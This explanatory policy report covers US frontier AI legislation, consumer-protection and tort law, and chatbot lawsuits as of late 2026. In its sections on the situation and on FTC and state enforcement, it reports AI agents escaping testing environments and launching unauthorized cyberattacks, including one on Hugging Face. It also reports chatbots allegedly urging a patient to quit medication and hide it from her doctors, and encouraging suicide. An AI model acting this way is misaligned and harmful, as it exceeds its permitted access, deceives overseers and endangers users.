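# New laws for advanced AI: whether they are needed, and whether catastrophic-risk framing wastes policymakers' attention

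## Two disputes about laws for advanced AI

Frontier AI legislation covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but Congress has passed none. Supporters argue that these systems could contribute to disasters that ordinary law would address only after the damage was done. Critics raise two objections, often together. The first is that consumer-protection, product-liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies, so a special statute adds little. The second is that talk of catastrophe takes up policymakers' limited attention and leaves the harms AI already causes unaddressed.

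Events in 2026 drew more attention to the question. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, launched unauthorized cyberattacks, and by the autumn many industry leaders were saying that governments should help supervise AI's development, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A September poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centers, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity prices from those afraid of losing control of AI.

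### Frontier models and dedicated law

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data, so that it can produce many kinds of output and other people can adapt it to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time. Lawmakers often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources, so the models at the frontier tend to be the ones that took the most computing power to train. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The models at the frontier change quickly. The committee's examples from September 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude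 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have overtaken both.

A dedicated law here means a statute written specifically to oversee frontier models or their developers. SB 53, the American example, requires the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must do what their document says, but the law does not prescribe how safe a model must be.

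"Catastrophic risk" ordinarily means the risk of mass death or very large damage from one event or course of events. In law, each statute sets its own numerical minimum. California's is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

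SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a state board to oversee frontier developers. Newsom also convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. Other legislatures have chosen a similar design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus, across American states and abroad, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI.

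### General law

General law applies whatever the technology, so it covers AI without a new statute. A company that deceives its customers breaks consumer-protection law whether it sells cars or chatbots. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and product liability holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods. Both belong to tort law, the law of civil claims for injury. Civil-rights law forbids discrimination in matters such as employment and housing. Wang and Barocas (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators were applying existing rules on jobs, credit, housing and public benefits to automated decisions for years before ChatGPT appeared. A much larger test of existing law began in October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that its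 chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

People usually contrast the two instruments by timing, though the distinction is rough. A dedicated law mostly imposes duties before any harm occurs (ex ante), while tort law works afterward (ex post), since nobody can sue for an injury that has not happened. But the prospect of paying damages changes what a sensible company does beforehand, and a state that fines a developer for failing to publish a safety framework is also acting after the fact.

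Some laws fit neither description. New York's law on companion chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, forbids chatbots from certain behavior toward users under 18, such as suggesting that they are real people with emotions. It applies specifically to AI, but it regulates one use of AI, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. California has also made a small fix to general law. Since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a company sued there over harm from its AI may not argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

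### Instrument and framing

The two objections to frontier legislation concern different questions. One is whether to write a dedicated law or rely on general law, which is a choice of legal instrument. The other is whether to present AI policy as a matter of catastrophe or of present harms (discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, injury to chatbot users). This is a choice of framing, which means presenting a problem so that one aspect of it stands out. Either kind of law can address either kind of harm, but the two disputes are easily mistaken for one because many campaigners for dedicated law talk about catastrophe and many defenders of general law talk about present harms.

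| | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Law written for AI** | California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers disclose how they manage the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage | The proposed AI Civil Rights Act, which would ban decision-making systems that discriminate; New York's chatbot law for children |
| **General law** | A negligence or product-liability suit against a developer whose model helped to cause a disaster | The eight states' consumer-protection suit against OpenAI |

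The upper row includes every statute written for AI, because the clearest examples on its right side concern particular uses and would apply to modest systems as well as frontier models. A dedicated law in the narrow sense could also belong on the right side, since a legislature that can require frontier developers to publish how they manage the risk of a biological attack can also require them to publish how they test for racial bias.

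Tort law aimed at catastrophe is the combination with the fewest ready examples. Victims of an AI-assisted attack can in principle sue the developer for negligence, whatever their chance of winning. Crowell & Moring's survey of pending measures includes two federal proposals that would strengthen their position, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act. Both would create a right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Each falls between the rows because it would be a new statute about AI but would use the traditional tort remedy, in which the injured party sues after the harm. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the CLAIM Act draft would hold a developer liable when its system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. SB 53 defines part of catastrophic risk in a similar way, as conduct by a model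 that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a human had done it. A big enough cyberattack by an unsupervised agent could thus require its developer to file a report in California and, if Congress had passed the draft, expose the developer to a lawsuit.

The boundary between established and less-established risks has also shifted. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sorted AI's risks into those with visible effects, such as deepfakes, bias and privacy violations, and less-established ones that scientists still disagreed about, such as the loss of human control. A year later AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. These attacks are present harms at their actual scale, and people who fear catastrophe see them as small examples of what they have been warning about.

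Keeping the disputes apart matters because evidence on one settles little about the other. If the eight states win their case, that will show that consumer law can be used against a chatbot company that deceives adults, but not that anyone could recover damages from a bankrupt developer after a pandemic. Likewise, a legislator who comes to believe that catastrophe is remote may still want a new statute on automated hiring. The distraction hypothesis, that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms, is a separate claim about how legislatures behave. It could be true or false whichever instrument turns out to be better.

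### Who holds what

Supporters of dedicated law range from companies that want disclosure rules to campaigners who want development to stop. Labor unions, civil-society organizations, AI safety groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic, backed SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic said that the bill would formalize what it and its main competitors already did, and that without the bill companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The legislature also found that voluntary reporting had become common but that not every developer's reports were consistent or sufficient. Anthropic's argument seems reasonable, though a company that already complies with a rule gives up little by endorsing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. They have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities,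 and to pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

People who cite general law as a reason for restraint start from the view that AI is less exceptional than supporters of new laws think. Wang and Barocas describe a school that regards generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as a "normal technology" and would strengthen existing rules and agencies before taking drastic measures. Their own analysis includes one of the better arguments for this side. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a law aimed at the model can only target technical features, such as its size or the computation behind it, which are poor indicators of most harms. They would regulate uses and effects instead. But they also say that enforcing the law, whether old or new, will require new tools, so they are not claiming that the present arrangements are enough.

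Not everyone who resists a dedicated law relies on general law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, complaining that its revenue threshold would exempt small developers of dangerous models. At least in their stated position, they accepted the catastrophe framing and disputed the bill's design. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) objects to "heavy-handed" regulation but still sees room for light-touch rules that address core concerns.

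Some consumer advocates and progressive writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They argue that if the law already applies, governments should be using it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why anyone would panic when existing laws are available. They object to the catastrophic framing as much as to new laws, and argue that mass panic is the worst setting for making sound policy. They suspect that the AI companies' heavy spending may explain the talk of a slowdown better than safety does, and they describe the companies' plans to coordinate as the makings of a cartel. The eight-state lawsuit puts this group's position into practice. A legislator who hears that existing law is enough can tell the two groups apart by asking whether the speaker would also support more investigators and more lawsuits.

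Others want both instruments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and AI liability rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, while also promoting the CLAIM Act. Even SB 53, the leading dedicated law, leans this way. Its findings state that the purpose is more transparency, and add that safety will depend in part on developers' "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Due care is a term from negligence law, so the legislators who wrote SB 53 seem to have expected general duties of care to contribute to safety.

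### The situation in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have closely similar frontier AI laws. New York amended its statute in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and Illinois followed the same model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No federal frontier statute exists, though in September President Donald Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The rival federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act, which began with Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and would require audits and incident reports, the Sanders-Casar ban, and a bill to make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, with margins that Lau and colleagues put at 56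 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They will lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and will be much further from the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence," according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, but some Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, favor stricter liability for AI companies. Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and Congress has not settled whether a federal law should preempt, or displace, the state laws. National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come first, and warns that many of the bills may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

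## Checking what consumer-protection law already covers

The claim that existing law covers AI is too broad to check all at once, but a legislator can take one harm at a time and ask which statute forbids the conduct, who may enforce it, what they must prove, and what a court could order if they won. For consumer harms in the United States, the usual starting point is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts and practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, so a consumer who loses money to a deceptive company can complain to the agency but can't sue under it.

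### The two tests in Section 5

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and courts have used it since. A company breaks the rule if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. What it said, omitted or did must also be material, meaning that it would probably affect what people buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the software's work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC didn't need an AI statute to bring the case because the violation was in the advertising.

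Unfairness requires no false statement. Congress wrote the test into the Act in 1994, and all three parts must hold:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or harm to health or safety. A small loss for each of a million people counts, but distress alone usually doesn't. Section 5 also covers acts "likely to cause" such injury, so in principle the FTC can act before anyone gets hurt. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency has already taken action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. Treating careless supervision of an AI agent the same way would be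 a small extension.

### State laws and sector laws

Every state also has a UDAP law, its own ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices. In most states consumers can sue under it, and state attorneys general can seek penalties for each violation. The wording is usually broad enough to cover any technology. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, report that California, Oregon, New Jersey and Massachusetts have said biased results from AI models can violate their UDAP laws. They think other states' UDAP laws probably apply to AI too, so long as the harm resembles a traditional one such as deception, fraud or discrimination.

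Florida tested this breadth on June 1, 2026, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide. The suit includes a UDAP claim alongside negligence, strict liability and other counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Attorney General relies on the office's power to enforce the UDAP law in the public interest, so no injured customer has to bring the case.

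Sector laws go beyond honesty and fairness in general. Four fields have the most developed rules:

- **Credit.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and makes lenders explain refusals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the files behind many lending decisions.
- **Housing.** The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in renting, selling and lending for homes, including through software that screens tenants.
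- **Employment.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes protect disabled workers and those aged 40 or over.
- **Insurance.** State law does most of the work. It forbids "unfair discrimination," which means that insurers must justify different prices by different risks and may not use certain characteristics at all.

Much of the argument over AI in these fields concerns disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without good enough reason. The theory suits algorithms because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to avoid the theory as far as the law allows. As Brennen and colleagues point out, his order changes neither the statutes nor the Supreme Court's interpretation of them. But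 when federal agencies decline to use the theory, states and private plaintiffs are left to bring the cases.

### Following one credit denial

If an online lender uses a model to reject a woman's application for a $5,000 loan, it must tell her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must also give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and the reasons must be specific. The regulation under the Act says it isn't enough to tell her that she fell short of the lender's qualifying score, so telling her only that the model rejected her is unlikely to be enough either. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, warned lenders that there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence." The duty comes from the statute, so it would still apply if the Bureau withdrew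 that guidance.

Her next step depends on the lender's reasons. If the lender cites a missed payment on a card she never held, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to learn which agency supplied the report, get a free copy and dispute the entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and she can then apply again with a corrected file. Existing law works well in this case, whether a person or a model refused her.

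The case is harder if her file is accurate but the model gave weight to her email provider and the time of day she shops. Brennen and colleagues mention both as seemingly neutral data that can skew lending. If those details stand in for her race or national origin, she may have a discrimination claim, but she can see only her own refusal, and a pattern would show up only across thousands of decisions. She needs a regulator with access to the lender's records, or a lawsuit that survives long enough for a court to make the lender produce them. If nobody intended to discriminate, she would have to argue disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted that theory for housing in 2015 but has not decided whether the credit statute allows it.

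The model may also be inaccurate and have wrongly predicted that she would default. The accuracy rules in the Fair Credit Reporting Act cover the information in her file, not the quality of the lender's forecast. Consumer law generally gives her no claim over a poor forecast that the lender explains honestly.

The FTC could investigate the same lender under Section 5 unless it is a bank, because banks fall outside the agency's authority. A deception case would need a statement to test, such as an advertisement promising that a person reviews every refusal. In an unfairness case, the injury would be lost or more expensive credit, added up over all the applicants. They couldn't have avoided it because they couldn't see the model. The lender would probably contest the third part of the test by pointing to faster decisions, lower costs and loans to borrowers whom older scoring methods would have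 rejected.

If she sues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and wins, she can recover her actual losses, her lawyer's fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The court can also order the lender to change its practice. If the lender failed to send the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, most courts have held that only the authorities can enforce that requirement, so she can't sue over the omission. A typical win is small compared with the work of proving that a model discriminates, and many people in her position would sensibly borrow elsewhere instead of suing.

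### Two surveys of existing law

In September 2025, supporters of rolling back state AI rules were arguing that existing consumer law already covered the most worrying risks. Brennen and colleagues, writing that month, checked that claim in five domains.

| Domain | What existing law covers | What it misses or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Biased tenant screening; rent-fixing among landlords | Antitrust law often requires proof of an agreement, which is hard to find when landlords use the same pricing software |
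| Employment | Discrimination by hiring and firing tools | Whether workers can fully use state privacy rights to see and correct the data behind those tools |
| Insurance | Unfair discrimination; in many states, explanations and appeals for denied claims | No duty to test a model's accuracy; in most states, no ban on proxy discrimination |
| Lending | Discrimination; unexplained refusals | UDAP laws require no audit or impact assessment in advance |
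| Information | Fraud; sexual deepfakes; lies about when and where to vote | Most other false speech, which the First Amendment protects |

Proxy discrimination is the clearest gap in what the law covers. An insurer may not charge more because of a customer's religion, but in most states it may use other data that happens to predict religion. AI systems are good at finding such data, and could do so without the insurer knowing. Health insurers face a stricter federal rule, and Colorado banned the practice for all insurers in 2021. Brennen and colleagues found no federal or state law that requires insurers to test whether their models price policies or assess claims correctly. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to test for discrimination but not for accuracy.

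The gap that matters most to the dispute over dedicated law is timing. Brennen and colleagues call UDAP laws "typically reactive." Enforcement may not start until someone has suffered a recognizable harm, and a company need not audit its model, describe its data or assess the model's effects beforehand. A new statute could require those steps. It could do much less about the gap in the information domain, because the First Amendment restricts new laws as well as old ones. A federal judge has already blocked California's ban on election deepfakes.

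The App Association's *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications* is more reassuring. The association, a trade group for software companies also known as ACT, reviewed many of the same statutes and concluded that AI is "generally within the scope of established legal frameworks." The document outlines a longer study and devotes roughly a paragraph to each law. The group invited comments until January 2026.

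The two surveys disagree less about the statutes than their conclusions suggest. They nearly agree that lenders who use a model must still give specific reasons. They differ because they set different standards for coverage. The App Association counts a harm as covered if a statute applies to it. It says, for example, that an employer may be liable under Title VII if its AI system disproportionately screens out protected groups. That is correct, but a rejected applicant still has to find out that the system did so. Brennen and colleagues also asked whether the law protects people adequately, which raises questions about advance duties, disclosure and problems of proof.

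Sources also disagree somewhat about the law itself. The App Association reads state UDAP laws as prohibiting the sale of AI systems that fall short of ordinary expectations of reliability and safety. If courts everywhere accepted that reading, much of the accuracy gap would close. Brennen and colleagues expect these laws to cover only harms that look like traditional consumer violations, which seems the safer prediction for a harm no court has seen before. The App Association has a reason to emphasize existing coverage, because its members would have to comply with any new AI laws, though that doesn't make its list of statutes wrong. Brennen and colleagues worked mainly from statutes and official statements, and they didn't measure how often consumers win.

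Neither survey helps much in judging whether laws like SB 53 are needed. Brennen and colleagues found gaps in the rules for particular uses of AI, but they treated the use of AI to devise biological or nuclear weapons as outside consumer protection.

### What an enforcer can win

Even a clear violation of Section 5 may cost a company little the first time, because the FTC generally can't fine a first offender for breaking Section 5 alone. For decades the FTC instead went straight to federal court and asked judges to make companies give back the money. The Supreme Court stopped that in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had been using, allows injunctions but not repayment.

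The FTC can still seek repayment under another part of the Act, but the process is slower. It must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard suits fraud better than an AI company's poor supervision of its agents. The agency can get money more easily if a company has broken a specific rule, such as the one on children's privacy, or an earlier FTC order, where penalties exceed $50,000 per violation. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did.

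The App Association notes that the FTC may require a company to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data, which could cost a developer more than a fine. But FTC orders have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out one that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to adopt a reasonable data-security program, because the order didn't say what the company had to do. An order to test AI models safely could fail for the same reason.

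*AMG Capital* doesn't bind the states. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California, which sued in November 2026, wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and profits. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. At one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 between them. But California courts have sometimes counted each deceptive message or each person misled, and ChatGPT is so popular that the total could then be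 enormous.

All of this depends on an enforcer with the staff and the will to bring cases. The FTC has two of its five commissioners, both Republicans. President Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025 (Boursorama, *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*). A third Republican, Christopher Mufarrige, had his confirmation hearing on December 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*, 2026). Two commissioners are enough to act. In October they voted 2–0 to make nine companies explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (National Law Review, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, 2026). Their priorities limit enforcement more than their number does. Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer-protection work, told senators to expect more cases about deceptive pricing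 in the coming year.

The record on chatbots and children shows how long the process can take. Jacobs, in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*, reported that in September 2025 the FTC ordered those three and several other companies to provide information on how they protect young users. The 2026 government lawsuits against OpenAI over harm to young users came from states, not the FTC.

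### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC opened a second, broader investigation in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped from testing environments and attacked outside systems. It confirmed the investigation on September 30. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

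The list suggests the agency may be considering deception or unfairness claims. To prove deception, it needs evidence of what the companies promised, such as their marketing, and evidence that their conduct fell short. The material on incidents and safeguards could also support an unfairness claim.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). By November 4 the agency had announced no action against Anthropic and had set no public date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). No later step appears to be public. The investigation may end without a case, but it may still affect how companies behave. In the papers for its stock-market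 listing, Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in its models' design.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that developers should be responsible for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, and that the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. Developers and safety researchers may dispute that description of the technology, but it is convenient for enforcement because a tool that followed its owner's instructions raises familiar legal questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a similar argument. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

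### When the victim is not a customer

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack took place during testing, and nobody was harmed by buying or using ChatGPT. Consumer law doesn't easily apply to such a case, though there are several ways to apply it.

One theory is deception. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how Bonta contrasts OpenAI's public safety promises with its conduct. On this theory, the attack is evidence that the promises were false and deceived OpenAI's users and the public. But liability depends on what the company said, so a developer that promised nothing, or admitted that its tests were risky, could run the same tests without deceiving anyone. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 reduce this problem by requiring developers to make statements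 that an enforcer can later compare with the facts.

The unfairness test in Section 5 requires injury to consumers, but they needn't be the defendant's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for check-writing software that fraudsters had used to draw on strangers' bank accounts. The FTC could argue that Hugging Face's customers are in a similar position, since the attackers reached five of their datasets. It would have to show that the injury was substantial, and OpenAI would reply that the attack did little harm. The argument gets weaker as the harm becomes less connected to a market, and it would be very weak for an attack on a government laboratory.

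A public nuisance claim does not have to involve a consumer. Under this old doctrine, a state can act against interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as safe water or passable roads, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. California argues that OpenAI is creating a public nuisance because its development of advanced models without adequate safeguards endangers critical infrastructure and the public. Of the theories now in use, this one comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, because it concerns danger to the public at large and the remedy is aimed at preventing future harm. It is also the least predictable. A California appeals court allowed a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids and warned against extending the doctrine to lawful products. OpenAI says that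 California is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That is a weak defense to a nuisance claim, but the remedy does have a practical limit, because a court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

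## Checking what product liability and negligence already cover

When an AI system contributes to an injury or a death, the victim or the family can sue in tort and win damages without showing that the company deceived anyone. They have to decide whether to treat the system as a product, identify a defect or a careless act, connect it to the injury, and find a defendant who can pay. A claim can fail at any of these points. Proof is usually the hardest part in ordinary injury cases, but after a catastrophe it may be harder to find a defendant who can pay the damages.

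### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence concerns the developer's conduct. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the duty to take reasonable care extends to everyone whom the activity foreseeably puts at risk, so the victim need not be a customer. Courts compare the defendant's precautions with expert opinion and usual industry practice. Obeying safety regulations helps a defendant but usually doesn't guarantee a win.

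Under strict liability, a bottler pays when a soda bottle explodes because of a hairline crack, even if the bottler wasn't careless and its inspections were excellent. Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts adopted this rule in the mid-20th century partly because customers couldn't see how products were made and manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices.

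The crack is a manufacturing defect because that bottle departed from its design. A product can also be defective because its design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous, or because it lacks an adequate warning of a risk that isn't obvious. Most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and a warning by whether it was reasonable, and both tests resemble negligence. Complaints about AI mostly concern design and warnings, so treating a chatbot as a product helps plaintiffs less than the term "strict liability" suggests. It does let them focus on defects in what the company sold, which may be easier to prove than carelessness by its staff.

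A separate kind of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and his coauthors think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add new activities to this category and typically don't apply the rule to products the maker has already sold.

### Following one death through the law

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medication. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for coming off the drug and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

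To use product liability, the parents need a court to accept that ChatGPT is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and his coauthors found that courts most often said software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. Services depend on human judgment, so doctors and accountants are liable only for negligence. Courts have protected publishers too. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a guidebook whose errors had led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. ChatGPT gives advice in words, as a doctor or a book does, but a company designs it once and supplies it to millions of people, as a manufacturer does. Sharkey argues that courts should ask whether something exposes society to grave, widespread harm rather than whether it is tangible. If the parents lose this argument, they can still claim negligence.

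On design, the parents point to a safer alternative in OpenAI's own rulebook for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the rulebook gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The parents argue that advice about medication should have had the same hard limit. OpenAI could reply that more than 300 million people a week, by its own count, ask ChatGPT about health, and that a broad ban would deny many of them useful help. It would have more trouble explaining why it couldn't ban plans for quitting a prescription drug without a doctor.

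ChatGPT tells users that it can make mistakes. A court would have to decide whether such a general notice was a reasonable warning about withdrawal from seizure medication, especially if the chatbot had also advised her to hide the plan.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill patients who take their medicine. The parents cite a drug level in her body that was one-fifth of the therapeutic minimum. They would also have to show that she would have kept taking the drug if not for ChatGPT. If a jury blamed both her and the company, California law would reduce the damages in proportion to her share of the fault.

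One set of chatbot conversations can raise two causation questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve everything, because it concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case concerns the suicide.

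### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on chatbot liability involved Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to simulated personalities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into sexualized conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

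In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction is easy to apply to age checks but harder to apply to the complaint that a chatbot is too agreeable, because that design flaw shows up only in its words.

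Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that point that a language model's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims that Google had supplied a component and aided the wrongdoing. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

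No jury or appeals court reviewed these conclusions. A January 7, 2026, filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though plaintiffs can cite it.

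The litigation may have changed the product even before the cases ended. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but the company was also under pressure from the FTC's inquiry and from legislators.

### Chatbot cases since Garcia

Most of the later suits name OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. OpenAI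 argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore outside product liability law. The families say OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a design defect.

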